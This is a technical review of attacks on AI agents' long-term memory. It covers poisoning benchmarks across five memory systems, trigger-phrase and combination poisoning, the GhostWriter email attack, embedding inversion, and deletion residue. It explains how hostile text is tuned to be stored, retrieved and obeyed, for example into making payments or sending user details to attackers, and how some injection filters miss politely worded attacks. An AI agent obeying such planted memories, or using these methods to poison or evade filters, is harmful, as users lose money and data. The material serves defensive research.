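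The main comparison uses 93 series of tasks. Each series stays within one setting and lasts 3 to 35 sessions. The agent runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that OpenAI recommends for high-volume work (*GPT-5.6 Luna*). Luna also does the memory systems' processing and acts as the judge.

### What each system keeps of a session

A-MEM stores each session as a note. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a note as containing the original content, its time, and keywords, tags and a short description that a model writes. The system embeds all of this text, finds the most similar older notes, and has the model decide which ones to link to the new note. The model may also rewrite the older notes' keywords, tags and descriptions based on the new one, so a note about a harmless session can change long after the session ended. In the benchmark, a search returned up to five notes, including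 linked ones.

Graphiti is the open-source engine behind Zep, a commercial memory service. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the stored input an episode, which Graphiti keeps whole. A model then extracts entities, such as people and products, and facts that connect them, such as "Kendra loves Adidas shoes" (Zep's *Context Graph overview*). Each fact has dates for when it was true and a link back to its episode. If a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti marks the old one as no longer valid but does not delete it. It always favours the newer fact, which is sensible for a change of address but could let a recent falsehood displace an older truth. In the benchmark, a search returned up to ten facts and no episode text.

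Letta grew out of a system described in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) and modelled on how an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* describes blocks of text that are always in the context window, a searchable history of older messages, and a searchable archive. A second agent can revise the blocks in the background, by default after every five steps, according to Letta's *Sleep-time agents*. Yang and colleagues turned this background processing on. Anything that reaches a block appears in every later session until an agent changes the block, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

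The current open-source version of Mem0 uses a single model call to extract facts from the material and add them to memory. An earlier version made a second call to update or delete existing entries. The current one only adds, so when information changes, both the old and new facts remain and the search has to rank the current one higher. It also stores the agent's statements about its own actions, such as having booked a flight, which the earlier version often ignored.

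Microsoft's *Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores both facts and episodes. It splits the input into segments, keeps each segment as an episode (in summary or in its original words), and extracts entries from it. Each entry pairs a short phrase naming its topic with a fuller text. In one of Microsoft's examples, a team's new deadlines go into an entry about the project's timeline, and short cues, such as a colleague's name, give other ways of finding it. Later news about the timeline can merge into the same entry. A search matches the query against the phrases and cues, can follow links over several steps, and returns the episodes behind the facts it finds.

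### From storage to action

The table shows what happened with hostile text that the team had not adapted to any particular memory system.

| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Acted on when retrieved | Later-effect rate | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
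| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |

A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta and Memora can all store a session's original text, so hostile text usually goes in with everything else. The write rates near 98% are therefore less alarming than they look, because storing the text doesn't mean a model mistook it for something the user wanted. Keeping the original wording also helps auditors, since it is the best evidence of where a derived entry came from. Mem0 passes everything through a model that picks out facts, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this step removed the hostile text in some runs. But this kind of step can also introduce errors, and Kwon found that mem0 turned hedged remarks into confident facts in an earlier test.

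The systems differ widely in how often they retrieve the hostile text. A-MEM returned some of it in nine out of ten later sessions, and Graphiti in one out of three. Once the text was in the context window, the agent acted on it about 23 to 24% of the time with four of the systems. The agent was as likely to obey retrieved text with Graphiti as with A-MEM, so Graphiti's low later-effect rate comes from retrieving the text less often.

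Mem0's figures show where a defence could act:

0.5670 × 0.1393 = 0.0790

In 1,000 later sessions, Mem0 would return hostile text in 567. The agent would act on it in 79 of those and ignore it in the other 488. This calculation omits the 60.75% write rate because the retrieval rate already includes the runs in which Mem0 stored nothing, and multiplying by both would count those runs twice.

The write rate helps explain the 56.70%. Dividing 56.70 by the write rate of 60.75 gives 93%, which is roughly how often Mem0 returned the text in runs where it had stored it. The figure is approximate because the runs differ in length. Mem0's search gave almost no protection once the text was in the store. Checking text before Mem0 stores it would help a lot, because a run that starts without the poisoned text in its store stays that way.

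A filter on retrieved entries could also help. Catching half of the hostile entries would reduce the later-effect rate to about 4%, as would making the agent half as likely to obey them. But how likely the agent is to obey depends on how persuasive the text is, and the attacker chooses the wording. A defence that keeps the text out of the context window doesn't rely on the model to resist it.

With Letta, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 15.30% of later sessions, but those sessions came from only 16.67% of runs. If the affected runs were of typical length, the agent obeyed in about nine out of ten of their later sessions. This is probably because the hostile instruction reached one of the always-visible blocks in those runs and not in the others. With A-MEM, nearly half the runs were affected, but only on some tasks, which would make a user's complaint harder to reproduce.

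A-MEM's retrieval rate is also partly due to the short runs. A-MEM writes one note per session, and a search returns up to five. In the first six sessions, the store holds at most five notes, so a search that returns the maximum returns every note, relevant or not. Based on the run lengths that Yang and colleagues list, the store was this small in 413 of the 709 later sessions (58%). An agent that has worked for someone for months would probably have more notes than one search can return.

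### Stored text that the search leaves out

In one banking run on Graphiti, the episode contained the hostile text word for word, but the facts returned for a later query omitted it. An auditor who found the text in the episode might wrongly conclude that it had influenced the agent. If the auditor checked only what the agent received, they might wrongly conclude that the store was clean.

The omission offers less protection than a deletion would. Graphiti's facts and episodes link to each other, and Rasmussen and colleagues suggest using these links to cite or quote the original source. If a developer later had the search return source passages along with facts, perhaps to make answers easier to check, the agent could be exposed to the omitted text without any new attack.

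Memora shows the opposite effect, in which a harmless fact can bring hostile text with it. In one search, Memora returned 12 facts and 7 linked episodes. The episode with the hostile text was returned only because a benign fact linked to it. To catch it, a filter would have to check the linked episodes as well as the facts before passing them to the agent. A retrieval log would also have to include whatever the search added through links.

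### Copies in new words

Hostile text can affect a later session through the entry that first stored it, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. It can also spread if a later session writes new entries that contain it or rewrites an existing entry to include it.

In the bank setting, the agent might read the hostile text in its first session, then retrieve the stored version in its fourth and make the $10 payment. The record of the fourth session includes the payment, which the memory system may store as something the agent did for the user. If it does, the agent finds two entries in the seventh session, an instruction to pay and a precedent for paying.

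The new entry is harder to trace. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it sends to the memory system, so that old memories aren't saved again each time. As a result, the record of the fourth session shows an ordinary request and a payment, with no hostile text. A reviewer who followed the new entry to its source would find only that record. To trace the entry back to the first session, they would need a log of what the agent retrieved before the payment.

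The table shows how often sessions that retrieved the hostile text got it at least partly from a later copy. "Tuned" refers to text the team adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | Original entry only | Later copies, alone or with the original | Later copies, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.28% | 39.72% | 62.84% |
| Graphiti | 81.86% | 18.15% | 37.33% |
| Letta | 77.28% | 22.72% | 53.52% |
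| Mem0 | 78.11% | 21.89% | 46.06% |
| Memora | 62.36% | 37.65% | 52.28% |

Yang and colleagues did not test deletion, but these figures roughly indicate what would happen if an operator removed only the original entries. On A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved the hostile text would still have found a copy, or 63% with tuned text. The true share could be higher, because deleting one entry makes room in the search results for another. It would be lower if the operator acted before the agent had made any copies.

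Two of the designs make such a cleanup harder. Mem0's extraction only adds facts, so a correction in conversation leaves the false entry beside the true one unless someone deletes it. A-MEM can rewrite the descriptions of older notes, so the hostile content could end up in a note created before the attack, and an operator who deleted every note created since the attack would miss it.

Sessions that retrieved copies may also have been more likely to go wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction make it look like an established requirement. This is plausible, and MPBench used similar repetition in its compaction attacks. But the results show only that spread and obedience rise together, and the cause could run the other way, since an agent that obeys more often also leaves more records of having obeyed.

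### Text tuned to each system

Tuning the text raised the later-effect rate on all five systems, by between 1.55 and 30.96 percentage points.

| Memory system | Later-effect rate | Later-effect rate, tuned | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on when retrieved, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.02% | 44.01% | 23.39% | 47.13% |
| Graphiti | 7.76% | 9.31% | 23.21% | 30.41% |
| Letta | 15.30% | 46.26% | 23.59% | 64.06% |
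| Mem0 | 7.90% | 21.02% | 13.93% | 29.33% |
| Memora | 20.38% | 29.76% | 23.65% | 32.07% |

Most of the increase came from the agent acting on the text more often once it was in the context window. On A-MEM, the write and retrieval rates barely changed, but the agent became twice as likely to act on what it retrieved. Mem0's write rate also rose, from 60.75% to 77.42%, so more of the tuned text passed the extraction step. Graphiti held up best because tuning slightly lowered its retrieval rate, from 33.43% to 30.61%.

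Tuning also reversed which sessions had the higher attack rate on every system. With the original text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 21 to 25% of the sessions in which it first read the text, and less often in later sessions. With the tuned text, it did so more often in later sessions. On A-MEM, the rate was 44.01% in later sessions and 19.35% in the first. A security test that covered only the first session would have shown an improvement on A-MEM, from 25.27% to 19.35%, although the rate in later sessions had doubled.

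The team then ran the tuned text with three other models, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, changing both the agent's model and the one that processes memory. Graphiti had the lowest later-effect rate with all three, and A-MEM and Memora stayed above 23%. Letta's rate ranged from 4.94% with GPT-5.4 mini to 46.26% with Luna. GLM-5.3-Flash received hostile text from Letta in every later session but acted on it in only 15.09% of them.

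The results for GPT-5.4 mini show most clearly why memory shouldn't be judged by tests of ordinary prompt injection. With Mem0, the model obeyed the tuned text in 64.52% of the sessions in which it first read the text, but in only 1.97% of later sessions. Mem0's extraction step was also an unreliable filter across models. The write rate was 70.97% with GPT-5.4 mini as the extractor and over 91% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash. A developer who switched models for better recall could lose much of the protection without changing the memory system.

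### Adding a history of ordinary conversation

A second set of runs mixed tasks from all four settings and lasted up to 60 sessions. The hostile text was still written to promote a goal in one setting, and the agent was much less likely to pursue that goal during unrelated work. With A-MEM, for example, the agent retrieved the text in 66.00% of sessions in other settings but acted on it in only 5.37% of those, compared with 27.26% in the setting it was written for. With Graphiti, the text never affected a task outside that setting.

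For most of the systems, the effect faded as more sessions passed, but Letta's later-effect rate stayed near 15% even more than 30 sessions after the attack. This would be expected if the text sat in an always-visible block, where newer entries couldn't displace it as they can in search results.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the mixed runs with a memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations, totaling about 500 messages on average. They don't explicitly say whether either set of runs used the tuned text, so the fairest comparison is between the two sets.

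| Memory system | Retrieval: no history | Retrieval: with history | Later effect: no history | Later effect: with history | Runs affected: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% | 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% | 45.16% |

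The history barely changed how often the text entered the store. It made the text harder to find, because the store now held many other entries that a search could return. When A-MEM and Memora returned the text, the agent obeyed it about 12% of the time, roughly as often as before.

Letta changed most, falling from the highest later-effect rate to zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what the background process promotes to the always-visible blocks. A separate test supports this. When the team inserted the tuned text halfway through a run instead of at the start, Letta's later-effect rate fell from 46.26% to 6.65%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.02% to 25.00%. The order in which an agent learns things therefore seems to matter a great deal on Letta, and a new agent may be far more exposed than one with an established history. Letta's zero effects in 124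 runs is a good result, but the runs used a single collection of histories, and the text was still returned in nearly 8% of later sessions.

A low failure rate per session can be misleading. With Memora, about one later session in 19 went wrong, but 45.16% of the runs had at least one such session. The rate per session may be the better measure of harm for hotel recommendations, but the share of runs affected matters more for bank transfers or leaked documents, where a single failure is enough to cause serious harm.

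Yang and colleagues found that poisoning had only a small effect on how often the agent completed its tasks in these runs, so users would get little warning from its ordinary performance. But poisoning did lower the accuracy of A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 when the agent answered questions about the earlier conversations. Hostile text can therefore make a memory less useful even when the agent doesn't follow the instructions in it.

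### How far the results carry over

The tests ran in a sandbox, with simulated banks and inboxes and fixed goals such as a $10 payment. Every attack aimed for an action or a recommendation, so the results provide little evidence about plausible false facts that merely mislead the agent. MemoryDojo also placed the attacker's text in only one source, while real attackers might use several.

The benchmark's agent was in some ways easier to affect than a real one. The benchmark searched memory before every task and always put the results before the request, while some agents search only when they decide to. In the main comparison, the hostile text also arrived before the agent had learned anything else. The runs with a history partly correct for this, but their histories were general conversations, such as requests for documentaries to watch. Records of similar office or banking tasks might compete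 more strongly with the hostile text.

A language model judged whether entries contained the hostile text, and Yang and colleagues do not report checking its judgements against those of human reviewers. The model also counted fragments, some of which may have been too incomplete to do harm. These problems affect the write and retrieval rates more than the later-effect rates, because the benchmark can compare the tool call for a payment or an email with the attacker's goal.

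The five systems also returned different amounts of text, which weakens the comparison between designs. A-MEM supplied up to 5 notes that could each contain much of a session, while Graphiti supplied 10 short facts and Mem0 up to 20. Some of Graphiti's advantage may come from returning less text rather than from storing relations. A test that gave every system the same number of tokens would help separate these two effects. Microsoft employs three of MemoryDojo's five authors and also developed Memora, but Memora was among the worst affected, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

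Yang and colleagues tested no defences and leave that to future work. Their results suggest that such tests should measure each stage separately. A filter that halved Mem0's write rate could be useful, while one that cleaned only Graphiti's episodes and not its facts might not change the agent's behaviour at all.

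## Vector indexes: embeddings and records harmful only together

Retrieval explained much of the difference between the five memory systems, and retrieval usually depends on comparing embeddings. The comparison doesn't account for who wrote an entry, so a stranger's sentence can outrank the user's own. A reviewer can't predict an entry's effect by reading the stored text, because the effect depends on later requests and on the other entries retrieved with it. The embeddings are also a confidentiality risk, since researchers can often reconstruct short texts from them.

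### How an index chooses an entry

A common measure of closeness between embeddings is cosine similarity, which treats each one as an arrow, or vector, and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For a query *q* and a stored entry *e*, it is

cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*e*‖)

The dot product *q* · *e* is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. ‖*q*‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by both lengths removes the effect of length, so the score depends only on direction and runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the arrows point the same way.

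Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning. For illustration, suppose there were only three, for hotels, cancellations and price. Nadia's later request for a room in Leeds with flexible cancellation might be embedded as *q* = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. Two entries are candidates for retrieval.

| Stored entry | Where it came from | Vector | *q* · *e* | Length | Score |
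|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers hotels under £120 a night" | Nadia | (3, 0, 4) | 10 | 5 | 10 / 15 = 0.67 |
| "Canal House refunds late cancellations" | Anonymous commenter | (3, 4, 0) | 14 | 5 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |

If the system returns one entry, it returns the commenter's. The calculation does not use the second column, so swapping the two authors would leave both scores unchanged. A developer can add a separate step that filters or ranks entries by source, but similarity alone ranks them only by how close they are to the request.

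### What the stored text leaves out

A reviewer who opened the index would see only rows of numbers. Memory systems also keep the text of each entry to put in the model's context window. A reviewer can read this text to learn what the store contains, but cannot tell from it which requests will retrieve an entry.

Whether an entry is retrieved depends partly on the other entries in the store. Suppose Nadia later saves another hotel's refund policy, with the vector (1, 1, 0). It scores 0.94 and pushes the comment about Canal House into second place, although nobody has edited the comment. If she deletes the new entry, the comment returns to first place. Retrieval also depends on the number of results returned and on links between entries. Yang and colleagues found a case where retrieving a harmless fact also retrieved a hostile episode linked to it.

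A reviewer could run a set of likely requests and record what the system returns for each. This is a better test than reading the records, but it covers only the requests the reviewer thinks of, and an attacker can choose a phrase that no reviewer would try.

### A poisoned entry that waits for a phrase

Two unrelated papers from 2026 use the name MemPoison. *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms*, from May, reports the attack on Hermes and studies whether poison can survive a step meant to keep only useful facts. *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats*, from July, by Gao and colleagues, studies records that look acceptable individually.

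Some earlier attacks combined a false statement with a trigger phrase and relied on the memory storing both word for word. An extraction step can discard the phrase, reword it, or store it in a separate entry. The May attack words the statement so that the phrase and the false content tend to stay together. The entry then has little effect until a request contains the phrase.

The researchers built a personal, a medical and a financial agent, and gave each 2,000 ordinary entries. They added one poisoned entry through a single turn of conversation, then asked each agent 100 test questions. The ranges below cover the three agents, and the later-effect rates are for questions that contained the trigger. AgentPoison is one of the earlier attacks, adapted to work through conversation.

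| Memory system | Write rate | Later-effect rate | Later-effect rate, AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store, no extraction | 100% | 92–99% | 43–72% |
| A-MEM | 98–100% | 89–90% | 6–31% |
| LangMem | 91–100% | 77–83% | 0–2% |
| Mem0 | 94–98% | 91–95% | 0–2% |

Extraction therefore worked well against the older attack but poorly against one designed with extraction in mind. In a control condition, the researchers planted the false content without a trigger. The memory systems saved it in at least 87% of attempts, but it never came back as the top result for the test questions. Two entries with much the same false content could therefore look equally bad to a reviewer but have completely different effects.

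Even when the store held 7,000 ordinary entries and only one poisoned one, the poisoned entry still came first more than 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues had found that a history of ordinary conversation made hostile text harder to retrieve, but in the May tests the questions contained the trigger phrase, which the ordinary entries lacked. On questions without the phrase, the agents stayed about as accurate as before, so a routine quality check would probably not have revealed the poisoning.

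One defence discarded entries to which a small language model assigned low probability. Its strictest setting cut the attack's success rate to 40%, but it also discarded useful memories, so accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. The other defence used a model to paraphrase both the entries and the requests. This stopped AgentPoison completely, but the new attack still succeeded 77 to 89% of the time.

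The tests on Hermes suggest that the model's judgement matters most when it decides what to save to memory. With three of the seven models, every attack succeeded. With Claude Opus 4.6, Hermes stored the poison in 20% of attempts and acted on it in 12%. The same model followed the poison 88% of the time in another test, where a separate memory system chose what to save and Claude only wrote the answers. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but a model that is fairly good at keeping poison out of its memory may still trust whatever is already there.

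The attack's main weakness is that someone has to use the phrase. The paper suggests that an attacker could hide it in a document the user asks about, or use it directly in an assistant that several people share. But in the tests, the researchers added the phrase to the questions, so the success rates don't measure how often it would appear in practice.

### Records that pass one at a time

Suppose three notes reach Nadia's agent on different days. One records that her client uses two booking agencies, another records that the newer agency is cheaper, and the third gives the newer agency's web address. Each note is plausible and might be useful. But if the address belongs to an attacker and the agent retrieves all three notes when Nadia asks for the cheapest booking, it will send her details to the attacker.

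Gao and colleagues built 1,227 hand-checked cases and ran them on ten models. In some cases, a single record is harmful by itself. In others, several records are harmful only in combination, like the three notes. In the rest, a record does no harm until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report. With no defence, the agents gave the attacker's answer in 63% of cases on average. The team then tested 12 defences, five of which are shown in the table.

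| Defence | One harmful record | Several records together | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Model judges each record before saving | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Retrieval favours reliable sources | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Combination of three methods | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

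The consistency check removed about nine-tenths of the harm from single records, but only a little over half of the harm from combinations and just under two-thirds from dormant records. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, because a check on one record can't account for what that record will later be combined with. That description fits combinations well but dormant records less well, since the paper's example of a dormant record is a standing instruction to copy a report to an outside address, which a careful human reader would question immediately. The blind spot is also only partial, because the combined defence cut the harm from both combinations and dormant records by more than three-quarters.

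Favouring reliable sources during retrieval had little effect on the harm from single or dormant records, but it cut the harm from combinations by two-thirds. This is probably because a combination fails if any record is missing. If three records each had an independent 80% chance of being retrieved, all three would be retrieved about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Lowering each chance to 50% would reduce that to one in eight. The results under write-time defences are consistent with this explanation. In 39% of the cases with several records, the records entered the store but were not all retrieved. When all of them were retrieved, they caused the harmful answer 84% of the time.

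To find out which memories caused an answer, Gao and colleagues ran the request again with some of them removed. Let Δ*ᵢ* be the change in the answer after removing record *i*, and Δ*ᵢⱼ* the change after removing both *i* and *j*. Their measure of interaction is

Ω*ᵢⱼ* = Δ*ᵢ* + Δ*ⱼ* − Δ*ᵢⱼ*

Suppose the answer changes either completely (1) or not at all (0). If the harm needs both records, removing either one prevents it, and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the two records are copies of the same falsehood, removing one changes nothing and removing both prevents the harm, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A reviewer who removed records one at a time would therefore find the harmful combination but miss the duplicates. Yang and colleagues often found later copies of hostile text, so duplicates are a realistic problem.

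For ten retrieved entries, such tests take 10 reruns to cover each entry alone, 45 more to cover every pair and 120 more to cover every group of three. A model's answers can also vary between runs. Gao and colleagues avoided most of this work because they had planted the poisoned records and knew which ones to remove. Removing them made 89 to 96% of the harmful answers clean, so identifying the records is harder than undoing their effect.

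### Ordinary requests that bring poison back

A poisoned entry can be retrieved without a special phrase if its subject is common enough. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack on office assistants that read a user's email and calendar. The attacker sends a message containing, for example, a false change to a colleague's email address, and the assistant saves it. When the user later asks the assistant to email that colleague, it retrieves the false address because the request and the saved entry are both about the colleague.

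The team tested 16 such scenarios on five memory designs, each with four models. The assistants stored the poison in about 98% of trials. With GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they retrieved it in about 94%. The later-effect rate averaged about 60% across all the models, though the paper is unclear about whether this counts every trial or only those in which the assistant retrieved the poison. ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks instead of facts, was generally the least affected, at 28 to 63%.

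The attacker worded each message to resemble the later request that was meant to retrieve it, using a different embedding model from the assistants' own. The wording seems to have mattered. When Torres and colleagues tried a standard prompt injection that was not worded for later requests, the assistants stored it about as often, but it affected later sessions in at most 16.7% of trials, largely because they seldom retrieved it. A reviewer may therefore learn more about an entry's danger from its closeness to everyday requests than from how hostile it sounds.

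Prompt-injection filters gave little protection. DataFilter detected none of the messages. PromptArmor detected 85% of those worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as polite requests or statements of fact. These polite requests and statements are the same kind of weak-signal attack that Dash and colleagues' detectors often missed.

The team's own defence scores each record before saving it, partly by its source, and checks it again when a request retrieves it. Unlike a review of the store, the second check can compare the record with the actual request. With the strictest scoring and both checks on, the attack succeeded in under 12% of trials with three of the models and about 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, and the assistants lost little of their usefulness. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. The second check also mainly evaluates retrieved records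 individually, so it might pass records that are harmful only together.

The rates may also be high because each assistant's memory held only five simulated working days. After a year of email, a message about a colleague's address would have to outrank more entries to be retrieved. But a larger memory might lower the rates less than expected if the poisoned entry remained the closest match to the request.

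### Recovering text from vectors

Research on embedding inversion, the reconstruction of text from its vector, has steadily weakened the assumption that embeddings are safe to store or share. Early work recovered only an unordered collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025).

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) made the major advance in recovering text from stolen vectors. Its system guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen vector, and corrects the guess, up to 50 times. It exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts from vectors produced by one open text encoder. It also recovered 89% of full names from the vectors of short extracts of hospital notes, in which invented names had replaced the real ones.

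Commercial encoders are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the method to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The health prompts were not patient records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. But the attack made at most five corrections, so a more thorough one might recover more. Training it took about 62 hours on five GPUs, and an attacker could then reuse it on any index made with the same encoder.

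Longer texts have some protection because they are harder to recover exactly. In the 2023 tests on an older OpenAI encoder, exact recovery fell from 61% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8% for texts of about 81, although the longer reconstructions still contained most of the right words. Agent memory gets little of this protection because it often consists of short statements, such as "Canal House refunds late cancellations" (about 40 characters).

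Attackers have also usually needed access to the encoder. Morris and colleagues queried it after every guess, and without that feedback a comparable version of their system recovered 4% of texts exactly instead of 52%. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) concludes that all the reconstruction attacks it compares need either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their vectors. Encoder access is often easy to get because many companies use the same few commercial encoders.

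In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly got around this requirement. They translated vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one, without any matching texts, and could then infer details such as the subject of an email. For patient records, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 to the translated one in 1% of cases with one pair of encoders and 100% with another. Most of the experiments trained on a million vectors from each encoder, far more than one person's memory would hold, though a company's index might hold that many.

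Adding random noise to the vectors makes the text harder to reconstruct, but an attacker who knows or can estimate the amount of noise can undo much of this protection. In 2023, a small amount of noise reduced the quality of reconstructions to 13% of its original level and lowered search quality by only about 2%. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a system to remove much of the noise before reconstructing the text. This raised the score on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.19 to 0.49, compared with 0.63 for vectors without noise. Defenders can't easily solve this by adding more noise, because ten times the 2023 amount made the search almost useless.

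An index of personal text therefore needs the same protection as the text. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention limits that match those on the source material, and Morris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023. A thief who takes a whole memory store can usually read the entries without inverting the embeddings. Inversion matters most where vectors exist without their text, such as when a company sends only embeddings to an outside search service, or when embeddings remain after someone deletes the conversation they came from.

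## Deleting a conversation but not its summary

Like an embedding, a summary can remain after the conversation it came from is deleted, but anyone with access to the summary can read it directly. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information survives when an agent deletes a user's original messages but keeps the summaries made from them. Deleting only the messages protected the user no better than deleting nothing. All three methods that also changed the summaries removed everything the test could detect, but the test looked only for exact strings in the agent's replies.

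### Random markers in old conversations

The experiment used 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant remembers its user. The team added three sentences to each history as markers. Each gave the user's "private session token" as a random string, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. There are about 5.6 billion possible strings, so an agent that repeats the right one almost certainly got it from memory.

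The agent's memory held each history in one of three forms: the user's raw messages, a list of key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session. The team played an attacker who could question the agent but not open the store. They asked for the token directly, asked what the agent recalled about the user, and posed as developers demanding a dump of its memory. The extraction rate is the share of markers the agent repeated exactly. Useful recall is the share of ordinary questions about the user it answered correctly.

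| Form of memory | Gemma 3 12B: extraction | Gemma 3 12B: useful recall | GPT-4o-mini: extraction | GPT-4o-mini: useful recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Storing key facts instead of raw messages cut extraction by about 60% on both models and lowered useful recall by about five percentage points. On a stricter test of recall, which checked individual facts, the drop was two points or less. Retrieving fewer entries was a worse way to protect the markers. With raw messages on Gemma, retrieving one entry instead of six lowered extraction from about 90% to 47%, but it also lowered useful recall from 66% to 46%.

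The 60% reduction applies to random strings, which add little to a summary. Facts that can be paraphrased survived much better. On Gemma, recall of such facts was 44% with raw messages and 43% with key facts. A list of key facts is supposed to preserve information such as a diagnosis or a family quarrel, so these results don't suggest that summarising would protect it.

### Five deletion modes

Chen and colleagues then deleted the markers in five ways and repeated the questions. Their forgetting residue score is the higher of two extraction rates after deletion, one for raw records and one for summaries. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Gemma and the second for GPT-4o-mini.

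| Deletion mode | Raw record | Summaries | Residue, raw-message memory | Residue, key-fact memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged | 79% / 70% | 21% / 20% |
| Raw only | Marker removed, old embedding kept | Unchanged | 0% / 0% | 21% / 22% |
| Raw plus new summaries | Marker removed, text embedded again | A model rewrites them from the cleaned text | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
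| Full purge | Marker removed, text embedded again, empty entries dropped | Same treatment | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Tombstone | "[REDACTED]" replaces the marker, text embedded again | Same treatment | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Deleting only the raw record worked when the memory consisted of raw messages. When the memory consisted of key facts, the marker was still recoverable in about a fifth of cases, the same rate as with no deletion, within the margin of error. With one-sentence summaries on Gemma, the marker was recoverable in 19% of cases whether or not the raw record was deleted.

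This result follows almost directly from the set-up. With key facts, the agent revealed 21% of markers before any deletion, compared with 79% from raw messages, so it was apparently answering from the summaries alone. Deleting records it did not consult could hardly change its answers. The experiment is still useful because many products separate chat history from memory in the same way, and because it shows that three different repairs can work.

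Those repairs would suit different situations. Rewriting the summaries doesn't require anyone to find the deleted information in them, which helps if the summariser has reworded it. But it requires the rest of the original conversation, and Claude Code, for example, deletes old transcripts while keeping its notes. A purge or a tombstone can work without the transcript, but someone has to recognise every version of the information. A tombstone also shows a later auditor that something was removed. The surrounding text may still reveal the content or lead a model to guess it, which is why the team included this mode.

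### What a residue score of zero can miss

The deletion test used only 50 of the 500 histories. If a method leaves no residue in 50 independent cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, since a method with that rate would pass all 50 about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ = 0.045). The paper gives a confidence interval of zero to zero, but that interval comes from resampling results that contained no failures, which can only produce zero.

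How much of a deleted conversation a summary preserves also depends on how the summary is written. In *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), the summary copied the original messages word for word, and one direct question recovered the deleted secret in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had not seen the secret never produced it. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message reduced recovery to zero, but this relied on a complete record of which summaries those were, which real systems often lack.

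Searching for exact strings makes residue easy to count but misses other kinds. Saleh and colleagues also tested memories that no longer contained the complete secret but still held its three parts in separate records, with a known rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the secret in 62 to 99% of cases, even though a search of the store for the full string would have found nothing.

An agent can also act on a memory without mentioning it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, had agents learn a preference that the user later withdrew. After the researchers removed the preference from the source material, the agents never printed the forbidden text but still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes. The model's own summary had restated the preference in different words. Under Chen and colleagues' score, this would have counted as a successful deletion.

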